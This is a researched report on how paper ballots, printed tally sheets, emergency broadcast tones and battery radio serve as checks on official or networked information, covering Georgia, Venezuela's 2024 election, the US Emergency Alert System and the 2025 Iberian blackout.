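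No charges had followed by late November. *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board* (Groves, 2026) reported that the FBI had assigned about 260 analysts to the records. In November a state judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, ordered the county to give unredacted copies to the State Election Board, whose Republican majority has sought the records for years. The county appealed because the copies might reveal how individuals voted. A day later a judge paused the order (ABC News, *Judge halts order for Georgia's Fulton County to give 2020 election records*, 2026). A Princeton researcher had shown earlier in the year that artificial intelligence could exploit a weakness in Georgia's system to identify some voters' choices with high confidence. Publishing every ballot would let anybody repeat the count, but it becomes riskier as software gets better at linking ballots to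 people.

Other counties besides Fulton have faced such demands. Brumback (2026), in *Justice Department can keep 2020 ballots seized from Fulton County in Georgia*, reports that the FBI subpoenaed records of a 2020 election audit in Maricopa County, Arizona, and that the Justice Department demanded the 2024 ballots of Wayne County, Michigan.

### What paper voting costs

Equipment is the largest expense. Georgia agreed in 2019 to pay about $107 million for its present system, which includes some 30,000 touchscreens. When Pennsylvania's counties replaced their machines, those that bought ballot-marking devices for all voters paid about twice as much per voter as those that relied mainly on hand-marked ballots, according to a 2020 analysis by Christopher Deluzio and Kevin Skoglund. The second group still had to buy scanners, as well as a device for disabled voters in each polling place.

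Audits cost much less than replacing voting machines. Halderman told the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2017 that, by his estimate, risk-limiting audits of federal elections nationwide would cost less than $20 million a year. He estimated that replacing all the paperless machines then in use would cost $130 million to $400 million. Georgia's batch method, with more than a million ballots to handle in November, needs more labour than audits that draw single ballots. Audits also have to fit between election day and certification. Fulton County's *Notice of Risk Limiting Audit* (2026) gave the county from 13 to 17 November to finish.

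Counting everything by hand is much more expensive. Mohave County, Arizona, tried it on 850 test ballots in 2023. Its staff took three days and made 46 errors. They estimated that a hand count of the 2024 election, with about 105,000 ballots, would cost $1.1 million, or roughly $10 a ballot. The county's supervisors voted against the hand count. Georgia's full hand count in 2020 covered about 5 million ballots in under a week, but only for one contest, while Mohave's ballots had dozens.

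Poor custody can also be expensive. In 2021 the Arizona Senate took Maricopa County's 2.1 million ballots and its voting machines and gave them to a contractor, Cyber Ninjas, for a review that cost several million dollars, most of it from private donors. The contractor's hand count gave Biden 99 more votes than the official result and Trump 261 fewer. Because the machines had been out of the county's custody, Arizona's secretary of state warned that nobody could vouch for them any longer, and the county replaced them for about $2.8 million.

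## Venezuela's printed tally sheets in 2024

Fulton County had only one set of original ballots, so whoever held them controlled the evidence. In Venezuela, each voting machine prints its results on paper, and rival parties keep copies. After the presidential election of 28 July 2024, the National Electoral Council declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner but never published the detailed results. His opponents published their copies, which showed him losing by more than two to one.

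Maduro's main opponent was Edmundo González, the opposition coalition's third choice. María Corina Machado had won the coalition's primary with more than 90% of the vote, but the authorities disqualified her. The council then failed to register her replacement, citing a technical problem.

### What a machine prints

*Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela*, the final report of the Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections worldwide, describes the system in detail. Venezuelans vote on touchscreens. The machine prints a slip showing each vote, which the voter reads and drops into a box. When the polls close, the poll workers and the parties' representatives, known as witnesses, sign on the screen with a finger. The machine then prints an *acta*, a tally sheet on security paper that looks like a very long shopping receipt. It shows the votes for each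 candidate, images of the signatures, a hash of the vote record stored in the machine, a digital signature, and a QR code of the results that a phone can read.

The machine prints the tally sheet before the operator connects it to a phone line, a mobile network or a satellite and sends the results to Caracas. Someone who tampered with the transmission or the central computers therefore could not change the printed sheet. The machine prints further copies for the witnesses, usually after the transmission, although the software also allows this earlier.

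A faulty machine could still print a wrong total. To guard against this, poll workers open the boxes of more than half of the machines and count the paper slips in public. They choose the machines after the polls close, usually by drawing papers from a hat. Carter Center observers watched the closing at only seven polling stations, where this process went smoothly. In 2021, ten academic experts representing both the government and the opposition read the voting software line by line. Before the 2024 vote, the opposition urged its supporters to trust the machines, so the dispute that followed was about what happened after the machines had counted.

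### The announcement

Shortly after midnight the council's president, Elvis Amoroso, announced that Maduro had 51.2% of the vote and González 44.2%, with 80% of the results in. The council called Maduro's lead of 704,114 votes irreversible, although by its later total about 2.3 million votes were still uncounted.

The vote counts were also suspiciously neat. The council gave Maduro 5,150,092 votes, González 4,445,978 and the other candidates 462,704. To the nearest whole vote, these are 51.2%, 44.2% and 4.6% of the total. With ten million votes, one candidate's count would fall that close to a multiple of 0.1% by chance about once in 10,000 elections, and two candidates' counts about once in 100 million. Somebody probably calculated the votes from the percentages. An official who had been given only a total and rounded percentages might have done this innocently, but the detailed results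 would have shown whether the percentages were right.

Amoroso blamed a cyberattack for delays in transmission, although the council had earlier said the transmission network was isolated from the internet. The council later said an attack on its website prevented it from publishing results by polling station. The Carter Center pointed out that the council could have given the parties the results on a flash drive. In *The records confirm that Edmundo Gonzalez obtained 70% of the votes*, Jennie Lincoln, who led the Carter Center's mission, told Chamorro that witnesses in the transmission room had seen 92% of the votes arrive by midnight without a failure.

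The council also cancelled three audits scheduled for the following days. One would have compared the results in the memory of a random sample of machines with the central record, the printed sheets and the paper slips. On 2 August the council announced new totals from 96.87% of the sheets, again without a breakdown. Two years after the election it still had not published a breakdown, according to Runrun.es' *A dos años del 28J* (2026).

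### How the opposition collected its copies

Machado's coalition had expected a false announcement and had prepared for months. ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets* describes the preparations, largely from interviews with people who took part. The coalition trained about 90,000 party representatives to stay beside the machines until the results had gone to Caracas, and not to leave without a sheet. They learned that the law allowed them to be there, and they used a purpose-built app to report problems and scan each sheet's QR code. Campaign workers received the scanned results at once and could begin adding them up that night.

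The opposition also wanted images of the sheets themselves. Volunteers took them to places with scanners that could handle the long strips. If a witness felt unsafe or could not get there, another volunteer met them and carried the sheet by motorcycle, car, bicycle or boat.

The collection was incomplete. Officials kept some witnesses out of voting centres, and Caracas Chronicles' *Actas* reported that soldiers and council officials had stopped some sheets from being printed or had taken them away. Enrique Márquez, another candidate and a former council member, said that most of his witnesses never got in and that those who did received no sheets, despite the right to a copy.

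Machado said at about 1 a.m. that her side had 40% of the sheets. By that evening it had more than 70%, and eventually 24,532 of 30,026, or 81.7%. The campaign put the scans on a website where voters could enter their identity number and see the sheet from the machine they had used. A few days later it released the whole collection for anyone to download.

### Three independent checks

Reporters at the Associated Press wrote software to read the QR codes in the published images. *Vote tallies provided by Venezuela opposition casts doubt on official election results* (Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis, 2024) reports that the software could read 96% of the images and that the rest were of too poor quality. Colombia's Electoral Observation Mission (MOE), a civil society group, used a script that three programmers had made public, which could not read 2,580 of the images (*Review of tally sheets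 and electoral documents*, 2024). The group also compared at least 100 sheets with its database by eye and found no errors. The Carter Center checked the opposition's typed-up figures for a random sample of 100 polling stations and found that every figure matched the photographed sheet.

| Who counted | Share of sheets | González | Maduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Carter Center | 81.7% | 7,156,462 | 3,241,461 |
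| Garcia Cano and colleagues | 79% | 6.89 million | 3.13 million |
| MOE Colombia | 73.1% | 6,392,350 | 2,891,553 |
| Electoral council, 2 August | 96.87% | 5,326,104 | 6,408,844 |

All three checks gave González about 67% of the vote and Maduro about 30%. The council's total cannot be reconciled with them, because it gave González a million fewer votes from 97% of the sheets than the Colombian group found on 73%, and adding sheets can only raise a candidate's total. The council's turnout figure of about 60% did match the sheets.

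All three checks started from the images on the opposition's website, so they are less independent than they look. Their agreement shows that the opposition added correctly, but not that the sheets were genuine. Garcia Cano and colleagues wrote that the Associated Press could not verify the sheets' authenticity.

### Could the sheets have been forged?

Maduro and his campaign manager, Jorge Rodríguez, objected that the published sheets lacked signatures from poll workers, witnesses and the council's representative. On 22 August the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, the country's highest court, ruled that Maduro had won and called the sheets "faked", according to the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA.

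Missing signatures are weak evidence of forgery when officials had barred some of the people who should have signed. The Carter Center examined several paper originals and found that they were on the council's security paper and had the expected signatures, hashes and digital signatures. This is good evidence, but only for a few sheets, and finding a code on a sheet doesn't verify it. The hash comes from a record inside the machine, so a full check needed data that the council held. The Colombian group looked into a social media rumour that signatures were repeated. Among at least 100 images, it found one case of similar-looking signatures, with different identity numbers beside them, and said that only a handwriting analysis could settle it.

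The better argument for the sheets' authenticity is that other copies existed. Lincoln said that each machine printed several that night, sometimes as many as twelve. Witnesses from Maduro's party were entitled to the same sheets. A forger would therefore have had to invent thousands of results while the other side held the true ones. The ruling party could have exposed a forgery by publishing its copies from some of the same machines and showing that the numbers differed. Neither the party nor the council published any.

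Lincoln thought that copies held by rivals would also limit what the government could do. If officials had altered the council's sheets in the following weeks, the altered sheets would have contradicted the copies already in circulation.

Separately from the opposition's collection, people had filmed and photographed results at polling stations on election night and posted them online. Venezuelan fact-checkers compared these posts with the sheets on the website and found them consistent. The published images also varied in quality, as one would expect if thousands of people had used their own phones. Together with the silence of the other copy-holders, this evidence makes the forgery claim very hard to believe.

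The court's review did little to rebut the evidence from the printed tally sheets. The judges published no method and excluded opposition witnesses, and nobody documented the chain of custody of the material the electoral council supplied. Promotional videos showed masked staff looking through what appeared to be tally sheets.

### The missing 18%

Even if every published sheet was genuine, the opposition could have held back the ones that favoured Maduro. The Carter Center tested the most extreme case, in which every registered voter at the 5,494 polling stations without published sheets turned out and chose Maduro. Those stations had 3,576,544 registered voters, and González led by 3,915,001 votes on the published sheets. He would still have won by 338,457 votes, or roughly 50% to 48%.

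The Colombian group reached the same conclusion using the council's own turnout figure. It subtracted the votes in its database from the council's national total, which no party had disputed, and found that fewer than 2.9 million votes were missing from the database. That was too few to erase González's lead of 3.5 million in the votes it had.

Maduro may well have done better at the missing stations than at the rest. The council had opened 1,762 new voting centres, and the opposition and independent experts said many were in his party's strongholds. It also required witnesses to be registered at the polling station where they served, which made it harder for the opposition to staff those centres. González's true share may therefore have been lower than 67%. If turnout at the missing stations was also 60% and Maduro won them 60 to 40, González's national share would be about 63%.

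The sheets record only the votes cast, so even an accurate tally could not account for people who were unable to vote. About seven million Venezuelans had emigrated, but the rules for registering abroad were so strict that only 69,211 of them were on the electoral roll.

### What the collection cost

Volunteers bore most of the labour and danger. The people who described the operation to reporters spoke anonymously because they feared retribution. Witnesses had to stay in buildings guarded by soldiers, militia and ruling-party loyalists, in some cases until after 11 p.m.

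Publishing the sheets also created a risk for the people who staffed the polling stations. The Colombian group noted that the images include their names, identity numbers and signatures. These details help outsiders check a sheet, but they also let the security services identify who signed it.

At about 3 a.m. on 2 August, half a dozen masked men broke into the opposition's headquarters and took documents and equipment. The raid could not undo the publication of the results because the campaign had already put its scans online. According to the EUAA, 24 people were dead and more than 2,000 were in detention after the protests that followed the announcement. In September a court ordered González's arrest on charges that included forging public documents, and he fled to Spain. Machado went into hiding.

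### A proven result and an unchanged government

The sheets persuaded many governments. The United States recognised González as the winner on 1 August. Brazil and Colombia, whose presidents were allies of Maduro, did not recognise González but pressed the council to release its data. Other governments were not persuaded, and the speaker of Russia's lower house said that Russian observers had seen Maduro win legitimately.

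None of this removed Maduro, who began a new term in January 2025. More proof would probably have made no difference, because the institutions that could have acted on it did not lack information. Lincoln believed that the council knew its announcement was false, since it had received every machine's results. The council and the court supported Maduro, and the military seemed to accept the announced figures. In Georgia, by contrast, officials whose own party had lost still certified the count. An offline record can show who won, but courts, officials and soldiers must accept the result for the winner to take office.

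Singer (2026) reports in *From the 2024 election fraud to a new negotiation* that an American military operation removed Maduro from power on 3 January 2026 and that he is now in jail in New York. Maduro's former vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president instead of González, and the United States is now her main foreign backer. According to Infobae's *Machado y Rodríguez se lanzan en campaña para unas elecciones* (2026), the American plan is to renew the Supreme Tribunal, then appoint a new electoral council, and then call an election. Machado wants the vote in 2027, but Martinez (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date*, that nobody had set a date.

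The opposition's paper copies spent part of this time in Panama, out of reach of the Venezuelan authorities. According to Acento's *María Corina Machado anuncia que llevará a Venezuela las actas electorales*, Machado returned to Venezuela in October 2026, thanked Panama's government for keeping the copies, and promised to bring them home.

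## The United States emergency broadcast chain

Venezuela's opposition had days to compare paper copies, but a person who hears that a missile or a flood is coming has minutes and may have no phone signal. The United States built its Emergency Alert System (EAS) for that situation. It lets the president, the National Weather Service and thousands of state and local offices interrupt radio, television and cable programmes with a warning, and part of it works without the internet. Someone with a battery radio can use it as an anchor, checking a rumour or a text message against official warnings on a local station. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the government's end of the system, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, writes the rules for the stations.

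### Two paths to the same station

The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems*, an order from June 2026, describes two paths by which stations receive alerts. On the older path, they monitor one another's broadcasts. A station airing an alert first sends a burst of tones that encodes a short line of text called the header, which gives the type of sender, the kind of emergency, the counties concerned, the start time and the duration. The station sends the header three times in case static spoils one copy, then an attention signal and the spoken message. A decoder at the next station compares the event and the counties with its own settings. If they match, it interrupts the programme and sends out the tones and the message again for stations further on to relay in the same way. The FCC calls this a daisy chain, and no station in it needs an internet connection.

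On the newer path, an office writes its alert as a data file and sends it to a FEMA server, which adds a digital signature. The file format, the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), can carry pictures and map coordinates. According to Sage Alerting Systems (2026), which makes equipment for stations, each station's device fetches the file over the internet and checks the signature against a trust anchor it already holds. The same server also feeds the separate system that mobile networks use to send alerts to phones.

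A station that receives an alert by both paths must air the internet version and add the coded tones so that others can relay it. The tones do not carry the internet file's signature, so a station further down the chain that has lost its internet connection has only unsigned tones to rely on.

A message from the president to the whole country would start at 77 radio stations that FEMA calls Primary Entry Points. They are existing broadcasters, and FEMA has given them generators and backup communications equipment so that they can stay on the air during and after a disaster. APCO International, an association of public safety communications officials, told the FCC that these stations reach more than 90% of the population.

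No president has ever sent such a message, so nationwide tests are the best evidence of whether the chain would work. McLane (2026), in *FEMA Outlines Expectations for National EAS Test*, quotes FEMA official Al Kenyon calling the test "a proxy" for a real national alert. The latest test was on 17 November 2026, three years after the previous one. Langan (2026), in *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups*, wrote that initial reports indicated no major technical problems. The detailed data are due on 4 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *FCC System Records Nov. 17 EAS Test as Conducted* (2026).

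FEMA planned to start this test from its internet server, so a good result would be weak evidence that the chain could work on tones alone. The 2021 test is better evidence because FEMA sent it only over the air. About nine in ten of the participants that filed reports said they had received it.

The November test also set off an online rumour that it signalled a blackout or concealed an emergency, and FEMA replied on X, "No blackouts, no secret emergencies." EconoTimes' *FEMA Says U.S. Alert Test Was Scheduled as Routine Exercise* (2026) notes that the FCC had announced the exercise two months earlier, on 16 September. That announcement worked as a modest advance commitment because anyone could see that it predated the rumour. FEMA still had to use a social network to vouch for a broadcast, although people are supposed to be able to use the broadcast to check what they read there.

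### Intruders at the stations

In February 2013, an emergency alert interrupted television programmes in Montana and Michigan, and a voice told viewers that the dead were rising from their graves. Intruders had reached the stations' alert equipment over the internet, using factory passwords that nobody had changed. Only the content showed that the alert was false, because the tones were correct and came from the right transmitter. Someone later got into a cable company's equipment in Jefferson County, Washington, and sent subscribers more believable false alerts about a "radiological hazard".

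The intruders of 2025 attacked a different part of the station, the network link that many stations use to carry their programme from the studio to a distant transmitter. They took control of poorly protected equipment on that link. Their targets included a sports station in Houston, Texas, and the backup signal of a public radio station in Richmond, Virginia. The FCC says the intruders broadcast emergency tones, promotional material and a song with racial slurs. In April 2020, August 2022 and again in November 2025, the agency urged stations to secure their equipment. Successful attacks continued into 2026.

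Such an intrusion can spread beyond one station's audience if it includes emergency tones, because the equipment at other stations cannot verify who made them. Tones spread this way by accident in October 2014, when a radio host in Nashville, whose show aired on stations around the country, played a recording of the 2011 national test. Equipment in several states treated the old tones as a real message from the president and relayed them. The owner, iHeartMedia, paid a $1 million penalty.

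Listeners can often expose this kind of forgery by changing the station. An intruder who controls one transmitter does not control the others in town, and a real warning of a chemical leak or a tornado would be on several stations at once. This check needs only a radio, but it is less reliable if the false tones have spread to other stations along the chain.

### The false missile alert in Hawaii

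At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. Radio and television stations carried the warning too, so changing the station would not have helped. The alert came from a mistake at the state's emergency management agency, not a break-in. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill at the change of shift, and the recorded message that staff heard included both the word "exercise" and the wording of a real warning. One officer took it for a real attack, selected the live alert and clicked to confirm it.

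The agency telephoned the US military's Pacific Command and learned within about three minutes that no missile was coming. But it had no correction ready and did not send one until 38 minutes after the first alert.

Digital signatures could not have prevented this, because the alert came from the right office. The phone call to Pacific Command was an out-of-band check that produced the right answer, but the agency made it after the alert had gone out. The state responded by requiring a second person to confirm missile alerts and by preparing a cancellation message in advance. These procedural changes would also hinder an intruder who had stolen one officer's password.

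Comparing channels failed in Hawaii for the same reason. Phones, radio and television agreed because they were all repeating one source. A resident who wanted independent confirmation had to wait or reach somebody with separate knowledge, such as the military.

### Why the tones carry no signature

Signatures could at least stop stations from relaying forged tones. In 2018 an expert council that advises the FCC examined what signing would require, and the FCC relies on its figures. The tones carry only about 65 bytes a second, roughly one line of print. A signature made with a 2,048-bit key is 256 bytes long, so one copy takes about four seconds to send. The council assumed that stations would send it twice and estimated the total delay at 8.6 seconds. The FCC expects each station in the chain to add this delay, so a warning that three stations transmit in turn would reach listeners about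 26 seconds late. That delay matters much more for a tornado on the ground than for a slowly rising river.

The larger difficulty is that signatures could make the old path depend on the internet, even though that path exists for emergencies in which long outages are likely. To check a signature, the equipment needs a current certificate for every sender it might hear from. Certificates typically last a year, and stations would download the new ones online. A station that had been cut off could therefore reject a genuine alert because the sender had changed its certificate during the outage. If senders renewed at random times through the year, about 4% would do so during a two-week outage and about half during a six-month outage.

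Noise would cause further losses. Sage Alerting Systems points out that if static ruined every copy of the signature, the equipment would have to reject an alert whose header had arrived intact.

The cable industry's association, NCTA, asked the FCC to phase out the old path, calling it a Cold War technology. The FCC declined, reasoning that a second route makes alerting more resilient and that closing it would leave a gap in delivery. The main evidence for this comes from broadcasters. *Comments of the National Association of Broadcasters* (2026) reports that cell sites were out for four days after the 2023 Maui fires, almost two weeks in parts of North Carolina after Hurricane Helene in 2024, and up to three weeks in some Louisiana parishes after Hurricane Ida in 2021, while local broadcasters stayed on the air. NAB represents the stations and does not count those that went silent, but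 its figures for mobile networks come from government reports. An online-only alert system would have been useless to many people in those places for days.

The FCC therefore asked the industry whether any design could add signatures to the old path without making it depend on the internet.

### Two designs for signing the tones

The two equipment makers that gave the most detailed answers think signing is feasible. Both would have stations download and store certificates in advance so that they could check alerts while offline. This reduces the certificate problem but does not remove it, because the stored copies would go out of date in a long enough outage.

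Digital Alert Systems and Sage Alerting Systems disagree about how much delay signatures would add to an alert. Digital Alert Systems (2026) proposes an 86-byte block, of which 64 bytes are a compact elliptic-curve signature. The rest includes an identifier for the alert, a short code telling the equipment which stored key to use, and the year. The existing header has no year, which makes it easier to pass off an old recording as a current alert. Each station would send the block three times after the header, and one intact copy would be enough. The three copies total 258 bytes and would take about four to four and a half seconds to send. Sage also used elliptic-curve signatures and expects 10 to 20 seconds. The four-second figure is best read as a target, because it comes from arithmetic, whereas Sage has tested a system of this kind, and because Digital Alert Systems already has its own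 version of the mechanism it wants the FCC to adopt.

The designs also differ over which stations would sign alerts. The FCC had assumed that every station in the chain would have to sign each alert again, which would mean giving secret keys to thousands of small broadcasters. Under Sage's design, a relaying station could pass on the original signature unchanged, because the signature can leave out the sender's identifier, the only part of the header that changes from station to station. Most stations would then not need to guard a key, although each would still use airtime to transmit the signature.

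An alert that starts on the internet path needs an additional signature, because FEMA's signature covers the data file but not the tones a station makes from it. Sage would include a signature for the tones in the file. Digital Alert Systems would let the first station sign a statement that it had received a valid file and translated it, using a key that carries no authority to issue alerts. Under Sage's approach, listeners further down the chain would have to trust fewer parties, since no station in between could sign a false translation, but the software that originates alerts would have to work out the exact tones in advance.

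Neither design would achieve much while the National Weather Service does not sign its tones. The service issues the vast majority of alerts and sends them in the old format over its own radio transmitters. Stations would have to keep accepting unsigned tones from it, so a forger could leave the signature off. Sage and the NAB both make this objection, and it seems decisive for now, so a rule for broadcasters would have to wait until the Weather Service signs its tones.

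The signature would also cover only the header. Sage acknowledges that it would not protect the spoken message, so somebody could in principle follow genuine tones with a false message. Signing would not have helped people listening to the Houston or Richmond stations in 2025, because a radio plays whatever the transmitter sends. It would protect the audiences of other stations, whose equipment would refuse to relay the forgery.

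Advances in codebreaking make a compact signature less attractive. Both designs use elliptic curves, one of the methods that the December 2026 findings put in doubt, and post-quantum signatures are much longer. A signature under ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, is at least 2,420 bytes long. Sending one copy as tones would take about 37 seconds, and three copies would take nearly two minutes. Sage had warned in August that keys would eventually grow too long for the slow data rate.

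Stations could be partly protected without signing the tones. A station with a working internet connection could compare the tones it receives with the signed file for the same alert, and accept tones alone only when it is offline. Sage says this comparison would become possible for weather alerts if the Weather Service also sent them to FEMA's server. An attacker would then have to cut a station's connection, or wait for a disaster to cut it, before feeding it forged tones. The old path would still be insecure, but the danger would be limited to times when stations are offline.

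### The proposal to reject unsigned internet alerts

The FCC's firmer proposal would require stations to reject unsigned alert files received over the internet. Current rules require them to reject a file with an invalid signature but allow them to air one with no signature. The FCC decided against this change in 2018 because many state and local offices had not yet started to sign their alerts. More than 2,000 offices now use FEMA's server, which requires signatures.

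The best evidence that stations could cope is the nationwide test of October 2023. Of the 20,682 participants that reported, 23 (about one in 900) had problems with the digital signature when they received the alert. Digital Alert Systems adds that 17 reported such problems when they passed it on, and concludes that checking signatures is manageable on a national scale. That conclusion is fair for alerts that FEMA signs, but the test did not cover the state and local networks that send files to stations without going through FEMA's server. Some of these networks may not sign anything, and the new rule would block their genuine warnings along with any forgeries. Digital Alert Systems therefore wants officials to inventory these networks before the rule takes effect, but insists that none should stay exempt permanently.

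The NAB supports the proposal and asks the FCC to introduce it in phases. It also wants equipment to alert the station's staff when a signature fails, because operators cannot check whether a rejected message was genuine if they do not know about it. In Hawaii, a phone call established the facts in three minutes, and a visible warning would prompt a similar call.

The FCC (2026) took comments on its notice until 31 August and replies until 29 September. It does not appear to have reached a decision by early December.

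### What the new security rules require and cost

The FCC's June order addressed the intrusions without waiting for that debate. It requires stations to change default passwords and use strong ones, install security updates promptly, and put their equipment behind a firewall or similar barrier. The rules cover both the alert decoder and the equipment that carries the programme, because an intruder can send false tones from either. They were to take effect 60 days after publication, around the end of September 2026.

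Many stations lacked these basic measures. In the 2023 test, about 23% of the alert units ran outdated software or were models that no longer received regular updates. REC Networks, which advocates for small stations, had earlier found 730 alert units whose login pages anyone on the internet could reach.

The FCC estimates that the rules will cost no more than $26 million a year. It counts about 25,800 participants, made up of 21,658 broadcast stations, 4,139 cable facilities and three satellite companies. It allows each one ten hours of a manager's time a year at $65 an hour, then adds 7% for wage growth and 46% for benefits, which comes to about $1,000 per participant. The FCC considers this an overestimate, since many stations already do the required work and some of the participants it counted are exempt. But $1,000 is an average, so a station that has to hire somebody to install a firewall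 could pay more.

The FCC also estimated ten hours in 2022, when it proposed that every participant write a full cybersecurity plan. National Public Radio replied that the estimate was "off by a factor of 10 or more". The National Television Association, a trade group, estimated that an initial assessment would cost $10,000 and the yearly review about $2,000. The FCC accepted that it had left out the cost of carrying out the plans, and it dropped the proposal. Ten hours is more plausible for passwords, updates and a firewall, though the order contains no survey of stations to support it.

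The FCC's case for the benefits is weaker. It calculates that the rules would pay for themselves if they prevented a disruption of 0.00009% of the American economy, but this calculation gives no reason to expect a benefit that large. Repeated intrusions through unchanged passwords are a better argument for the rules.

The industry's objections were mostly about who should have to comply. Native Public Media, which represents Native American stations, said its members lacked the money and expertise to take responsibility for network security. The FCC answered that intruders prefer poorly protected small stations, and that one weak station can feed a false alert to others. The NAB wanted the agency to contact the stations with outdated equipment instead of regulating everybody. The FCC replied that it could not inspect thousands of participants, and that years of warnings had not been enough.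 NCTA asked the FCC to modernise the technology first, but the agency would not wait while attacks were under way. Broadcasters' resistance faded after the agency dropped the larger plan. On the day of the vote, the NAB (2026) welcomed the rules as "reasonable safeguards".

Nobody has estimated the cost of signing the tones. Sage thinks most current equipment could be changed with a software update, but says this needs investigation. The NAB would support further rules only if stations did not have to buy new equipment.

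## Radio and newspapers when networks fail

American broadcasters defend the old broadcast alert system by pointing to hurricanes and fires that cut off phone service in part of a state. A blackout on 28 April 2025 tested the same argument across two countries, when the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 Spanish time (11:33 in Portugal). Almost eleven months later, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published an expert panel's final report. The panel found that a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators in Spain drove the voltage up until the whole system went down. Nobody could have told the public this on the day of the blackout because the cause was not yet known.

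### How long the phones lasted

Many mobile masts have batteries or generators, so phones did not all lose signal at once. *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse* (Kehoe, 2025) estimates how many people had no service from hour to hour, using background signal scans from phones, supplied by Ookla, the company behind the Speedtest app. Normally, fewer than 0.5% of Spanish users have no service. Within half an hour of the collapse the share was well above that, probably because small city transmitters and some remote masts had little or no backup. After two hours, about 12% of the worst-hit operator's customers had no service. Losses then slowed for a few hours before a second, larger wave. Kehoe infers from this pattern that operators had fitted batteries for roughly two, four or six hours. The worst point came between 21:00 and 22:00, when more than half of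 users in many regions had no signal.

That figure is for the badly affected regions, and the national share was lower. Kehoe (2025) estimates in *From Vulnerability to Resilience* that almost 70% of Vodafone's customers in Portugal had no service at 20:30 Spanish time, nearly twice the peak share for any Spanish operator. At the peak, the worst-hit Spanish operator therefore probably had a little over a third of its customers nationally without service.

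In Portugal, whether people kept a signal depended mostly on their operator. The share of customers without service peaked at just over 16% for MEO, which had batteries at many sites, and at nearly 30% for NOS. For DIGI, a newcomer with a small network concentrated in cities, it rose from almost zero to more than 90% within four hours, and most of its customers had no service for over a day. Kehoe suspects that central equipment in Lisbon failed as well as the masts.

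These figures understate the disruption, because a phone with a signal was often of little use. Home Wi-Fi had failed with the power, so people switched to the mobile networks just as operators were turning off 5G and reducing transmission power to save their batteries. According to Portugal Resident's *Future power blackouts*, the Portuguese regulator found that people could hardly reach the emergency number 112 from fixed lines but could still call it where at least one mobile network survived. The failures also hampered communication between the emergency services, and the government ordered a study on replacing their radio network.

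Power returned in stages. Engineers restart a dead grid by bringing up a few power stations that can start without outside electricity and building small separate networks around them. Power Peak Digest, a trade publication, reports that Spain had eight such networks by 15:30, and that operators had restored the Portuguese transmission system by 00:22 and the Spanish one by 04:00. In parts of Andalusia, more than half of mobile users still had no service at 06:00.

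### Radio on generators

Broadcast radio lasted much better. The listeners' ombudsman of RTP, Portugal's public broadcaster, reported in March 2026 that 95% of its radio transmitters had stayed on until the power came back. RTP put all its stations on one joint programme for 16 hours. Its own technicians drove from site to site to keep the transmitters running, without waiting for a contractor or a phone call. In Spain, Cellnex, which distributes much of the broadcast signal, gave a similar account of batteries, generators and fuel contracts in a sponsored article in the newspaper Ara. The article is advertising, but the number of Spaniards who heard the radio that day supports its main point.

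In INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, the engineer Manuel Ricardo points out that with both FM radio and mobile phones, a device communicates by radio with a station on the ground. The two systems differ mainly in how many stations they need. A mobile mast covers a small area and has to carry every call separately, while a broadcast transmitter on a hill can serve a whole district, and an extra listener adds no load. A country therefore needs far fewer broadcast transmitters and can afford a generator for each.

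The best evidence on listeners comes from CIS, Spain's state polling institute, which interviewed 1,752 adults in mainland Spain by telephone on 29 and 30 April. CIS's *Encuesta flash sobre el apagón eléctrico del 28 de abril* (2025) found that 49.6% already had a battery radio at home and another 3.3% bought or borrowed one on the day of the blackout. During the blackout, 62.1% listened to the radio to find out what was happening. When asked what they had missed most, 55.5% named telephones first or second. The interviewers could only reach people whose phones were working again, so the survey may slightly underrepresent the places where phone service took longest to return.

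Many people were slow to turn to the radio. Among those who listened, 41.7% did so within the first hour and 35.8% took more than two hours. Among all adults, only about one in ten had heard a broadcast within 15 minutes and about one in four within an hour. Some had to find batteries or go to a neighbour, and one listener told RTP's ombudsman that people without a battery radio went out to their cars to hear the news.

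Surveys paid for by Spain's commercial broadcasters gave similar results. RedTech, a radio industry magazine, reports that the number of people listening rose by 75% on the day, while time spent watching television halved. About two-thirds of listeners used a tabletop radio, one-third used a car radio, and around one in ten managed to listen online. One of the surveys also found that about 3% of people had bought a battery radio, close to the CIS figure. The agreement with a state survey makes the broadcasters' research more credible. The RedTech article also claims that most mobile networks went down within an hour or two, but Kehoe's data contradict this.

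In the CIS survey, 38.8% of listeners rated the information from their main station as very good and 50.4% as good. But 59.6% of all respondents called the Spanish government's information insufficient. Those who did mostly wanted to know what had caused the blackout and when power would return, and broadcasters could not find out either of these things.

The phone failure also affected radio, because reporters struggled to reach their studios. Some Portuguese listeners complained that they heard a great deal about Lisbon and Porto and little about their own districts. RTP does not have a journalist in every district, and the ombudsman concluded that the station needs backup links for emergencies. Listeners also cannot ask questions, so someone who wants to know whether the local hospital is open has to hope that a presenter mentions it.

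### What false claims spread, and who spread them

The first false report appeared before most people had reached a radio. *Disinformation about the blackout went around the world*, by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, reports that a Facebook post in Portuguese appeared at 12:56, 23 minutes after the collapse. It was presented as a CNN article and quoted Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, blaming a Russian cyberattack. The text then spread on WhatsApp and in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. Alvise Pérez, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, repeated it on his Telegram channel, according to Euronews (2025). Essential Business' *First posts blaming Russia for April 28 blackout came from Portugal* reports that researchers at the Lisbon university institute Iscte think the original may have come from Portugal.

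The Commission and CNN Portugal both denied the story, but copies kept circulating. People who received the message before losing their signal could not have received the denial on their phones, so radio was the obvious way to reach them. In *Legislativas 2025*, a study of the Portuguese election campaign then under way, Cardoso, Moreno and colleagues (2025) found that the fake article had no significant effect on the campaign. They were more concerned about how fast it had spread through private messages, where platforms cannot remove a text or add a correction.

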